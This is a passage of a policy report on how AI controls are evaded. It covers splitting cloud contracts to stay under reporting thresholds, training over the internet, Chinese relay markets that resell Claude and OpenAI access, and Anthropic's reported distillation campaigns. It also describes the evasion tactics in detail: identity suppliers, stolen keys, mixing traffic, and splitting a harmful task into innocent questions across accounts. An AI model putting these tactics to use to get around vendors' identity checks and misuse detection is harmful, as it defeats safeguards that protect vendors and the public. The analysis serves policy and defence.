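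Alibaba can fall back on its home market and on chips it designs itself. Its capital spending rose 60 percent in the quarter that ended in September 2026, but that spending came before the rule and so is not evidence of a response to it. Smaller developers without their own chips or data centers have fewer options and may depend more on foreign rentals.

China's commerce ministry has reacted more sharply, promising countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). If Washington softens enforcement to protect its trade truce with Beijing, developers may be able to wait instead of finding another route.

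The cost model suggests that many developers will turn to smugglers only if they can't get a licence, can't use Chinese chips and can't keep their rentals below the threshold. Smugglers can't expand as easily as a software service, so a sudden increase in demand would probably raise their prices, at least until they found more supply.

### Splitting work to stay under a threshold

A customer can also divide a job among several providers so that none of them sees enough to act. Kryś, Sharma and Egan call this "compute structuring" in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), after the bank customers who split cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. This has become more practical because developers can now train a model at several sites that exchange data only occasionally.

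The November threshold equals about 758 H100s, which could do roughly 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in that time would take two blocks of that size. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take more than 40, and one on the scale of Grok 4 more than 200. Splitting a job therefore helps much more with a medium-sized model than with a frontier one. A customer with 200 contracts has to deceive 200 providers about its parent company or find 200 that don't share information.

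The rule requires operators to add up linked data centers, but two unrelated providers may not know that they share a customer. Kryś and colleagues suggest that providers could monitor how much data a group of chips sends and to which network addresses, but say this would be difficult unless providers shared what they saw. In one training run split across sites, the sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and a customer could make the pattern less regular.

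Banks partly solve the same problem by sending their suspicious activity reports to a single agency. Cloud providers have no equivalent. A central register of large customers could reveal that several providers serve the same parent company, but it would also give the government detailed information about lawful businesses. Without good checks on beneficial owners, the register would fail if a customer used a different shell company for each contract.

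### Peer-to-peer computing markets

Peer-to-peer computing markets let people rent out spare chips to strangers, but many still rely on a company as an intermediary. Vast.ai, for example, is an American company that handles renters' accounts and payments, so a government could require it to check their identities, as it could any cloud provider. Akash is more decentralized, because it matches renters with chip owners on a blockchain and lets renters pay from a self-hosted wallet. An American company, Overclock Labs, created Akash, but people can use the market without going through the company's website.

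These markets have generally let people rent chips without the identity checks a bank would do. *Prime Intellect's Case for Decentralized AI*, by defi-kai, describes a similar design at Prime Intellect, a company developing a blockchain protocol for computing. Participants can join and leave without presenting credentials. The protocol was still on a test network at the time, and Prime Intellect was an identifiable company that a regulator could approach.

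The number of high-end chips on offer is hard to establish, because the markets publish their own counts and chip owners have a reason to exaggerate. In 2024 the market io.net had to deal with large numbers of fake chips. Akash listed hundreds of chips of all kinds in 2025, while a frontier cluster has tens of thousands. Renters also may not be able to use the listed chips together, since they may be in different countries with slow connections between them.

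Even if a market has no operator, a government could require the owners of the chips to check customers, as the November rule does for data centers. This would be workable for a business with 500 advanced chips but much less so for thousands of people with one gaming card each. Most of those cards are useless on their own for training a large model, so the danger depends on whether people can combine them.

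### Why training over the internet is difficult

Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to synchronize every small change to its weights. In the simplest arrangement, each site has a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites combine their changes and start the next step from the same weights.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, one full exchange takes about 19 minutes:

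140 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,120 seconds

The same transfer takes a few seconds inside a data center, where machines can exchange tens of gigabytes per second. If a training step takes 40 seconds and the sites exchange everything after each step, they spend 97 percent of their time waiting for data to arrive over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

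Developers can reduce waiting by letting each site take many steps before it exchanges anything. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, calculates how much the weights have changed, and averages that change with the other sites' changes. At 40 seconds a step, 500 steps take about five and a half hours, so a 19-minute exchange adds little delay.

The sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 and rounded each to two bits. Each site saved what it left out and added it to later updates, so small changes were delayed but not lost. Counting the labels that show where each change belongs, the updates were 146 times smaller than full ones at four bytes per parameter, or about 73 times smaller than in the two-byte example.

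| What the sites exchange | Computing before each exchange | Time to send it | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, after every step | 40 seconds | 19 minutes | 3% |
| Everything, after 30 steps | 20 minutes | 19 minutes | 52% |
| Everything, after 500 steps | 5½ hours | 19 minutes | 95% |
| Compressed changes, after 30 steps | 20 minutes | 15 seconds | 99% |

The table counts only the time to send one update. Each site must also receive and combine the other sites' updates, which takes longer as more sites join. The sites' copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If that trend holds, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data center to get the same result.

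Another method divides the model itself, so each participant holds only a few layers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used it in *Agora* to train a model mostly on consumer graphics cards, compressing the data passed between layers about a hundredfold. Participants came and went constantly, with 669 joining and 607 leaving, but the system still produced 63 percent as much training per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

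### The largest runs so far

The table estimates each run's computing by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). It compares each estimate with the one for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which the newest models have probably exceeded.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | How many times larger Grok 4 was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
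| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (Templar network, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |

Covenant-72B got 67.1 percent of the questions right on a standard test of general knowledge, about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that scored 65.6. This was a large improvement over INTELLECT-1 and the tested version of Consilience, which scored 32.7 and 24.2 percent on a test where guessing gives 25. But Covenant-72B was years behind the frontier when it came out.

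TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* describes a 100-billion-parameter model from 2026 as the largest decentralized training run yet. Macrocosmos, its developer, used 48 A100 chips in five American data centers. The run set a record for the number of parameters but probably not for the amount of computing, because 48 A100s at full speed would take about a year to match Covenant-72B's total.

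These totals are modest even compared with a conventional run by a small organization. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model that the nonprofit Open Athena began training in August 2026. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and is due to train on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. That comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times Covenant-72B's total.

Covenant-72B combined at most 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. With all 20 active, the minimum was 160 chips, less than half the November threshold. A developer could have rented the same capacity from one foreign data center without a licence and avoided the difficulties of training over the internet. Evading cloud checks is therefore a poor reason to use this method at its current scale. It would make more sense if governments sharply lowered the threshold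 or providers also refused small customers.

### Who could stop a run

The participants in Covenant-72B were also less hidden than the word "permissionless" suggests. Anyone could join through the Bittensor blockchain without approval, but *Orion-100B*, from the competitor Macrocosmos, puts the cost of the required eight B200 chips at about $50 an hour, which excludes nearly everyone. Its point about cost is sound. Most people who use that many B200s probably rent them from a cloud provider, which could check who they are.

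The reported exchange times also suggest that the training ran in data centers. Lidin and colleagues write that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, with download speeds limited to 500 megabits per second. But each compressed update was about two gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. The reported time fits a limit of 500 megabytes per second, which is much faster than nearly any home connection.

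The run also relied on Cloudflare, an American company, to store and deliver the updates. Cloudflare could have closed the accounts, though the participants might have moved to another storage company. Pluralis-8B had a more obvious point of control, a program called the Authorizer, which had to admit each participant. It checked that their software was genuine, and Pluralis Research could have made it check their identities too. As of 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralized training protocol, though some developers were aiming for one.

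A public training network is also a bad place for a secret project. In Covenant-72B, every participant had a copy of the model, and the developers published the finished weights. A military laboratory would have to show its model to strangers or control all the machines itself. If it controlled them, it would be using distributed training to combine several clusters it had rented or bought, which brings back the problem of split contracts. A public network most helps people who want an open model to exist and don't mind who else has it.

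### Will the gap close?

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) describes decentralized training as a third competitor, alongside the United States and China, that is already closing in. Brukhman founded CoinFund, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and so has an interest in the field's success.

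Enough chips exist for much larger runs. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest data centers each held less than 2 percent. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once gathered enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

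Epoch AI still thinks decentralized training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because developers will struggle to gather enough computing power. The comparison with Bitcoin makes this look easier than it is, because Bitcoin machines can do little except mine bitcoin, whereas the owner of an AI chip can rent it to an ordinary customer for a reliable income. A decentralized network would have to pay the owner at least as much, even though it uses the chip less efficiently.

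Large companies can also adopt any training method that works. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centers. Better methods for training over slow connections may therefore help the leaders grow and also help smaller networks catch up. Prime Intellect returned to a conventional cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project than its earlier decentralized ones.

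The decentralized training runs of 2026 don't show the growth needed to catch up. Epoch AI put the largest earlier runs at up to 6 × 10²³ operations. The 20-fold trend would bring the record to about 10²⁵ by the end of 2026, some 20 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a larger run on the network that trained Covenant-72B. The network had just been through a governance crisis. The number of parameters will matter less than whether the network can keep enough chips working for long enough to train them.

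### Running a model takes far less

Someone who downloads an existing model avoids these training problems. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing a million tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training Covenant-72B took over three million times as many. The model fits on a single eight-chip server, which needs no connection to other machines.

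Adapting a model also takes much less computing than creating one. Turning Covenant-72B into a chatbot took 14.8 billion tokens of further training, a little over 1 percent of the original amount. Work on this scale falls far below any threshold that regulators have proposed, and a customer can do it on one suitable server rented through a peer-to-peer market.

Running a model is also easier to split among machines than training one. Requests don't depend on each other, so servers in different places can handle them without exchanging weights. Prime Intellect used this to train INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 machines generating practice answers for a smaller group of machines to train on.

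Cloud checks can still limit people who want to run a model on a very large scale. DeepSeek needed about 1,800 chips for its public service in early 2025, and an attacker running thousands of copies at once would also need a lot of hardware. But a long run with an open-weight model in AISI's hacking tests cost less than $50. A threshold based on the number of chips will not catch someone who needs only one such run, even if the cloud provider correctly identifies every customer.

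## Identity checks at API vendors and the market that resells access

Anyone content with an open-weight model can avoid the API vendors. People who want the strongest closed models have to send each request to the vendor's servers, where the vendor can read and refuse it. That gives a vendor more control over an individual user than a cloud provider has. But relay services in China sell the same access through other people's accounts, usually at a fraction of the official price.

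### What the vendors check

OpenAI introduced identity checks for its API in April 2025. An organization that wants to use certain advanced models must submit a government identity document from a country OpenAI serves, and each document can verify only one organization every 90 days. This limit probably hinders someone who wants thousands of accounts more than the check itself does, because they must keep finding new people to supply documents.

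Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, writes that since 5 September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported places, including China. The rule applies wherever the business operates, so a Chinese company can no longer get access by having its Singapore subsidiary open the account. BIS later wrote a similar rule for data centers, but an API vendor will find such a rule harder to apply. A data center that rents out hundreds of chips has a few large customers and a contract with each. An API account can start with a bank card and a few dollars, and no vendor could afford to search company registers for every such customer.

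In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, but only when they want certain features or its systems flag their account. Qian mentions that she reached Claude from mainland China, through a connection that made her appear to be in Singapore, without triggering the check. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with how the check works. Outside those features, it can stop only users whose accounts have been flagged, so it depends on how well the vendor monitors accounts.

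Vendors also use identity checks to decide who gets more access than an ordinary customer. In August 2025 OpenAI announced a special access program for vetted life-science institutions, whose researchers can get answers about biology that the normal safeguards would block. It started a similar program for cybersecurity professionals in February 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organizations. Applicants to these programs must show that they qualify, whereas an ordinary customer gets access unless the vendor finds a reason to refuse. A relay operator can't get this kind of access by registering accounts in bulk and would have to steal or borrow an approved institution's account.

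### Company policy and law

Almost all of these checks are company policy. American law doesn't appear to require API vendors to verify their customers, although sanctions law forbids serving people on the government's lists.

| Rule | Who made it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Organization verification (April 2025) | OpenAI | Organizations that want certain advanced models through the API |
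| Majority-ownership rule (September 2025) | Anthropic | Businesses that Chinese and some other foreign companies control |
| Photo ID and selfie (April 2026) | Anthropic | Selected users |
| Vetted access for biology and cybersecurity | OpenAI and Anthropic | Professionals who want abilities that others can't use |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models (lifted by 30 June 2026) | US government | In practice, nearly every customer |
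| Registration and security assessment of AI services | Chinese government | Relay operators in China |

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the ban on Chinese users of Claude and ChatGPT to the US government. But Anthropic presents its ban as its own decision, made for national security reasons, and American agencies accuse Chinese companies of violating the vendors' terms of use. This difference affects enforcement, because a vendor that checks customers carelessly breaks no KYC law, and a student in Shanghai who buys access from a relay service has broken a contract. To prosecute a reseller, American authorities would probably need some other offence, such as card fraud.

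The US government briefly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively prevented everyone from using the models.

Chinese law also forbids most relay services because they offer AI without registering it. According to Qian, the authorities rarely punish small operators, but larger ones face more risk. This gives operators a reason to stay small, which makes the market harder for American companies to disrupt.

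### The supply chain behind a relay service

A relay service runs a server outside China. Customers send it their requests and pay in yuan, and it forwards the requests to the vendor as if they came from an ordinary account abroad. Western companies run similar-looking services legally, under agreements with the vendors, but the purpose of a relay service is to hide where requests come from.

Few operators do everything themselves. Qian found that most people in the trade handle one or two of these tasks and never deal directly with most of the others:

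| Part of the market | What it supplies | What vendors or governments can do | What they can't easily remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suppliers | Accounts that they register in bulk, buy or steal | Ban the accounts | The suppliers' ability to make or find more |
| Identity suppliers | Phone numbers, forged documents and people willing to pass a live check | Ask for stronger proof | Poor people who will sell their identity |
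| Relay operators | The server, customer accounts and billing | Block or shut down the server | The published software that runs it |
| Payment channels | Foreign cards for paying the vendor, and ways for customers to pay the operator | Reject the cards or freeze stablecoins | Payments in yuan inside China |
| Buyers | Money and, often without knowing it, data | Refuse those the vendor can identify | Demand for models that are better or cheaper |

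If a vendor shuts out one relay operator, the account suppliers still have accounts to sell and the customers still want model access. Qian writes that a new relay can be running within hours. Samourai Wallet's mixer depended on a single server, but relay customers can choose from public lists that rank services by price and reliability.

The identity suppliers respond to whatever proof a vendor requires. When forged documents or computer-generated faces fail, agents recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the check in person. Qian cites the black market around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that verifies people by scanning their irises, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. Such a person passes the check honestly, much like someone who opens an exchange account and then sells it. ("What the checks cost honest users, and proofs that reveal less" describes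 the harm to the people whose identities are bought.)

The buyers include professors, students, hobbyists, software developers and companies that use the models in their own products, and most are not AI laboratories. Some buy wholesale and resell. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, one occupant of a Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. These sellers operate openly and evidently don't fear the local police.

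### Why resold access costs less than the official price

The cost model uses the premium that evaders pay over the official price as a rough measure of how much the checks cost them. For relay customers this premium is negative, because they pay less than the official price. Qian reports that they usually pay one yuan for what would officially cost a dollar, and puts the typical discount at 70 to 90 percent.

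Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 relays for a security company. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* reports median discounts of 94 to 98 percent at the ten cheapest, which don't represent the typical relay. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard gives the rate as 13 cents per dollar of credit, but it works out to 0.13 yuan, or about 2 cents. At that price, the operator must be getting access some way other than paying the vendor's list price.

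Much of the resellers' discount comes from the vendors' own pricing. Vendors give free credit to new accounts and discounts to schools and businesses. They also sell flat-price subscriptions, expecting that most subscribers won't use their full allowance. Suppose a $200 subscription permits use that would cost $2,000 at API prices. An operator who shares it among several customers and uses all of it pays 10 cents per dollar of use. Reselling at 15 cents brings in $300, a profit of $100, while giving customers an 85 percent discount. This requires no theft, and a photo check on the subscriber would add the cost of only one identity, spread across many customers.

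Other accounts cost the operator almost nothing because someone else pays. Criminals open accounts with stolen cards or take over business accounts. Microsoft (2026) describes attacks on companies' AI systems that exposed the keys those companies use for paid access to vendors' models. A stricter check on new customers would not affect someone who uses a stolen key. Qian could not establish what share of relay traffic depends on theft.

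Some customers also get less than they pay for, because a relay sits between them and the vendor and can forward a request to a cheaper model while labeling the answer as coming from the expensive one. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany audited 17 relays using test questions with known answers. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 answered 37 percent of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82 percent for Gemini 2.5 through Google's official API. That gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how often the other relays cheat.

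Substitution makes the advertised discount misleading. If a relay charges 15 cents per dollar of official price for the best model but runs one with a fifth of the official price, the customer pays 15 cents for usage that officially costs 20. The true discount is 25 percent instead of 85. A relay can also overstate how much text the customer has used. Even an honest relay may cost the customer more than necessary, because vendors charge less to reread text that an account has already sent, and the relay loses that saving each time it switches accounts.

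The operator can also sell customers' logs. A log of a programmer working with Claude is valuable for training another model because it contains real problems, Claude's attempts to solve them and signs of which attempts worked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that operators offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. She found collections of Claude's reasoning, with no clear source, on a public website, but no proof that relay operators sell such collections systematically. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, *The Batch*'s article on her work, cautions that the work rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

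If log sales are common, they matter more for distillation than for price. A laboratory that bought logs could train on Claude's answers without opening an account or sending a request. The requests the vendor saw would come from thousands of programmers doing ordinary work.

### How big the market is

The best count of relays comes from Team Cymru, a security firm that studies internet traffic. News coverage in September 2026 put the count at either more than 10,000 or more than 80,000 servers. Both figures are correct, according to Markovic (2026) in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. The firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000. The increase may reflect a longer search as much as a growing market.

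Counting servers is also a poor way to measure the market, because one relay may serve thousands of customers and another a few friends. Qian describes developers who build their own relays so that no operator can read their data. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies use similar servers legitimately to reduce their AI bills. Team Cymru analyzed a sample of 100 servers and found that they carried traffic mostly from China to Western AI services.

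The first 10,867 relays used 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them. But more than 99 percent ran one of two related programs from the same developer. Removing the programs from the website that hosts them would probably achieve little, because other users have already copied the newer one more than 8,000 times. GitHub's removal of Tornado Cash's code had the same weakness.

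Team Cymru also measured traffic to 304 relays on rented servers in the United States. In eight days, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent these relays about 14 terabytes, an average of over 400 megabytes a day per address. That is a very large amount of text for one person to type, so the users were probably running automated tools, or many people shared an address.

Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic, 58 times as much as they received. Markovic reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the requests, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was distilling the model. The ratio seems to fit programming better, because a coding tool sends long files and the earlier conversation with each request and often gets back a short edit, while a laboratory collecting training data wants long answers.

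Chainalysis surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins. Even if the services were a random sample, the true share could be ten points higher or lower. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. The firm says it can't confirm the cause from its data, and a new model would attract hobbyists as well as laboratories.

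### The distillation campaigns

The vendors can see what no outside study can, namely the requests. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Matching traffic patterns, shared payment methods and request metadata |
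| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding and computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordination of tools | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

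In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to Uren, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer with a coding tool can easily make that many requests in an afternoon, so the average account would not have looked unusual, although some were surely much busier.

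A stronger identity check might cost such a customer little. If each of the 25,000 accounts had needed a real person's face at $30, the total would have been $750,000, a small sum for a company of Alibaba's size. Finding 25,000 willing people in six weeks would be a bigger obstacle, and prices would probably rise as agents ran out of easy recruits.

Anthropic's figures come from its own logs, which outsiders can't inspect, and the company has long argued for stricter export controls on China. Other evidence is consistent with its account. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions to collect its models' outputs. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) connects that accusation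 with the companies' earlier ones.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) followed with the most detailed government account, a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The agencies say that Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three laboratories in Anthropic's report, have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among their developers, which requires no relay service.

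Some of the agencies' details are wrong. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but then the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to doubt the stronger claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work rather than a supplement. To support that claim, the agencies would need to know how much the copied answers improved the models.

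The evidence that the Chinese government knew about the distillation is also thin. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies infer this without presenting direct evidence. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American companies face lawsuits from writers and artists who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission. The lawsuits may weaken the companies' moral complaint, but they are irrelevant to whether the accounts were fraudulent.

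### What vendors can do besides checking identity

The agencies recommend that AI companies detect suspicious behavior, alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. These immediate steps do not include stricter identity checks. That seems right for bulk distillation, because companies can learn more from the behavior of many accounts than from the identity documents for any one of them.

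Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all about the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. The accounts may also share a payment method or become active at the same moments. A relay service weakens these signals by mixing one customer's requests with those of many others. Anthropic describes the mixing as a way to avoid detection, whereas Qian's description suggests that it happens regardless of intent, because the laboratories use the same service as ordinary buyers.

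Anthropic was already using detection systems when it described them in February, and the Alibaba campaign began two months later. That campaign involved about as many accounts as the three earlier campaigns combined and nearly twice as many exchanges. So detection let Anthropic identify the customer but didn't prevent a very large extraction. Nobody outside the company knows how much larger the extraction would have been without detection.

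**Limits tied to an account's history.** The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed. A vendor can also keep a new account's allowance low at first. Suppose the vendor had limited each of Alibaba's 25,000 accounts to ten exchanges a day for the first 30 days and then allowed the actual average of 26. The accounts could have made about 17 million exchanges in the 45 days instead of 28.8 million. The operators would have needed about 42,000 accounts to reach the original total.

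Such a limit would also apply to honest new customers, and ten requests a day is too few for serious programming. Suppliers can avoid the limit by registering accounts early and letting them age. A stolen business account already has a long history, so this measure works best against accounts that suppliers register in bulk.

**Altered answers.** When a vendor bans an account, the operator learns that it needs another. The agencies suggest that vendors instead secretly give suspected distillers slightly worse answers, for example with less reasoning or in a different style. A laboratory could then spend weeks collecting data that does little to improve its model. But the agencies also say that Chinese companies test answer quality to detect such defenses. Vendors may also give honest customers worse answers by mistake, and SecureWorld notes that any heavy user might now wonder whether their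 answers have been degraded.

In the relay market, the tactic could have a side effect that helps vendors. Customers already suspect relay operators of substituting cheaper models. If answers get worse, customers can't tell whether the vendor or the operator is responsible, and an operator who sells the real model can't easily prove it. Customers who can't tell good relays from bad ones will pay less for all of them.

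**Shared intelligence.** A distiller can spread its requests among several vendors, cloud companies and legal resellers so that each sees only some of them. In some cases Anthropic confirmed its suspicions with partners who had seen the same actors. Team Cymru gave the affected vendors the addresses of the relays it found. SecureWorld notes that the agencies call for regular sharing without saying who would organize it or what legal protection the companies would have. AI vendors, like cloud providers, have no central agency to report to, and because they compete, each may hesitate to tell the others about its customers.

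Customers in the relay trade pay the operator mostly through WeChat or Alipay, which American authorities can't easily control. A stablecoin issuer could freeze an operator's coins, but customers could go back to paying in yuan. Unless the access is free or stolen, the operator or its suppliers must also pay the vendor, and they need foreign cards to do so. Card companies outside China can refuse to serve merchants who issue cards in bulk for this purpose. This would raise the price of paid accounts and make stolen ones relatively more attractive.

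### The dispute over whether Washington can beat the market

Uren doubts that the American government can do much about the relay trade, because it is profitable, many kinds of customers support it, and its participants have adapted to each new check. He expects them to adapt again to any restriction short of a complete ban. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) argue instead, in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, that the government has the tools to go after the resellers.

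The evidence supports Uren about the market in general. Vendors have added location blocks, phone checks, ownership rules and photo checks, yet resellers still sell access for less than the official price. Sanctions on resellers in Beijing would probably have as little effect as those on the Russian exchange Garantex, because the resellers take yuan from Chinese customers. But other measures might still work, since the low prices depend partly on free credits and generous subscriptions, which vendors could change without help from the US government.

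Resellers also use servers that American authorities can reach. The 304 relays that Team Cymru watched ran in the United States, and the Commerce Department's unfinished identity rule for cloud companies would have covered foreigners who rent such servers. Operators could still have rented elsewhere or through someone else, but the rule would have made American servers less convenient and left records for investigators. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman are therefore right that Washington has not used everything it could.

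**Bulk distillation.** The government can stop a laboratory from distilling a model by punishing the laboratory, without having to destroy the market it uses. Anthropic says that it traced all four campaigns to particular companies, and it told lawmakers that Alibaba has operations in the United States and shares listed in New York. Such a company has much more to lose than a reseller with a rented office. It also can't easily reopen under another name, which a banned relay operator can do the next day.

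Uren agrees that action against specific companies is more promising, but he thinks the government won't take it. He cites a Reuters report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid a conflict with Beijing. In April, the White House had promised only to "explore" ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. So the two sides disagree less about whether tools exist than about whether anyone will use them against companies that matter to relations with China.

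Nobody can know whether punishing a laboratory for distillation would deter the others until the government does it. A company that found the answers valuable enough might accept the punishment, particularly if it already expected to lose access to American chips. It might also switch to buying logs from relay operators. Investigators could then show that its model resembled Claude, but they would have no accounts to trace back to its staff. Punishing distillers could thus make evidence against them scarcer, even if it reduced distillation.

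Bulk distillers have to keep coming back because new models make old answers less valuable, as MiniMax's quick change of target suggests. Each return gives the vendor another chance to detect them. Vendors can therefore slow distillers down and make their data worse, which may be enough to preserve a lead of a few months, but vendors have not shown that they can keep a large laboratory out.

A single malicious user who wants help with one crime needs a few answers and may never return. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a widely used catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists hacking, fraudulent email and distillation among the possible uses of resold access. Qian argues that a terrorist could hide behind a relay just as a programmer in Beijing could. Cimpanu reports that relays already serve criminals who use hacked accounts or run services that produce fake nude images.

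Most of the proposed tools don't work against a lone criminal who needs only a few requests. Sanctions on Alibaba don't affect such a person. Methods that compare thousands of requests can't find a pattern in five, particularly if the user divides a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and the relay sends each through a different account. A ban has no effect if the user has already finished, and an identity check identifies only the person whose account the relay is using.

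But the vendor still runs the model when a request comes through a relay, so Qian goes too far in writing that vendors don't control the model's operation. The relay operator controls what reaches the vendor and what the customer gets back. If the operator forwards a request for help with a biological weapon, the vendor can recognize and refuse it without knowing who asked. A relay only removes the safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is, such as a permanent ban or a police report that names the user.

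An identity check is more useful against this kind of user when it protects a particular ability than when it protects the whole service. If a model refuses dangerous biology requests from everyone except vetted institutions, a criminal using an anonymous account from a relay gets only refusals. The criminal then has to jailbreak the model or get access through one of a few hundred institutions, each of which has a reason to notice misuse of its account. This works only if the model reliably refuses these requests from everyone else and no available open-weight model can do the same task.

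Using a relay is also risky for criminals. The operator can read every request, keep it, sell it or use it for blackmail, and may have replaced the model with a weaker one. Someone who follows dangerous instructions from a model of unknown quality could fail or get hurt. These risks may discourage careful people, but they don't help the police learn who made a request, because the operator who holds that record is in another country and has strong reasons not to share it.

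## Identity checks on open-weight models

A relay operator and the vendor behind it can both read customers' requests, but neither can read what someone sends to a model running on their own machine. A developer that publishes a model's weights can therefore check a person's identity only when that person asks for the file.

### What a check at download can do

Many developers don't use that chance. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download the model, change it and pass it on. Other developers set conditions, usually through Hugging Face, the American company that runs the best-known website for sharing models:

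| Condition | What the user does | What the developer learns | What exposes a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence acceptance | Logs in and clicks to agree | An account name and email address | Nothing |
| Gated repository | Fills in a form before the download | Whatever the user enters | Nothing, unless someone reviews the form |
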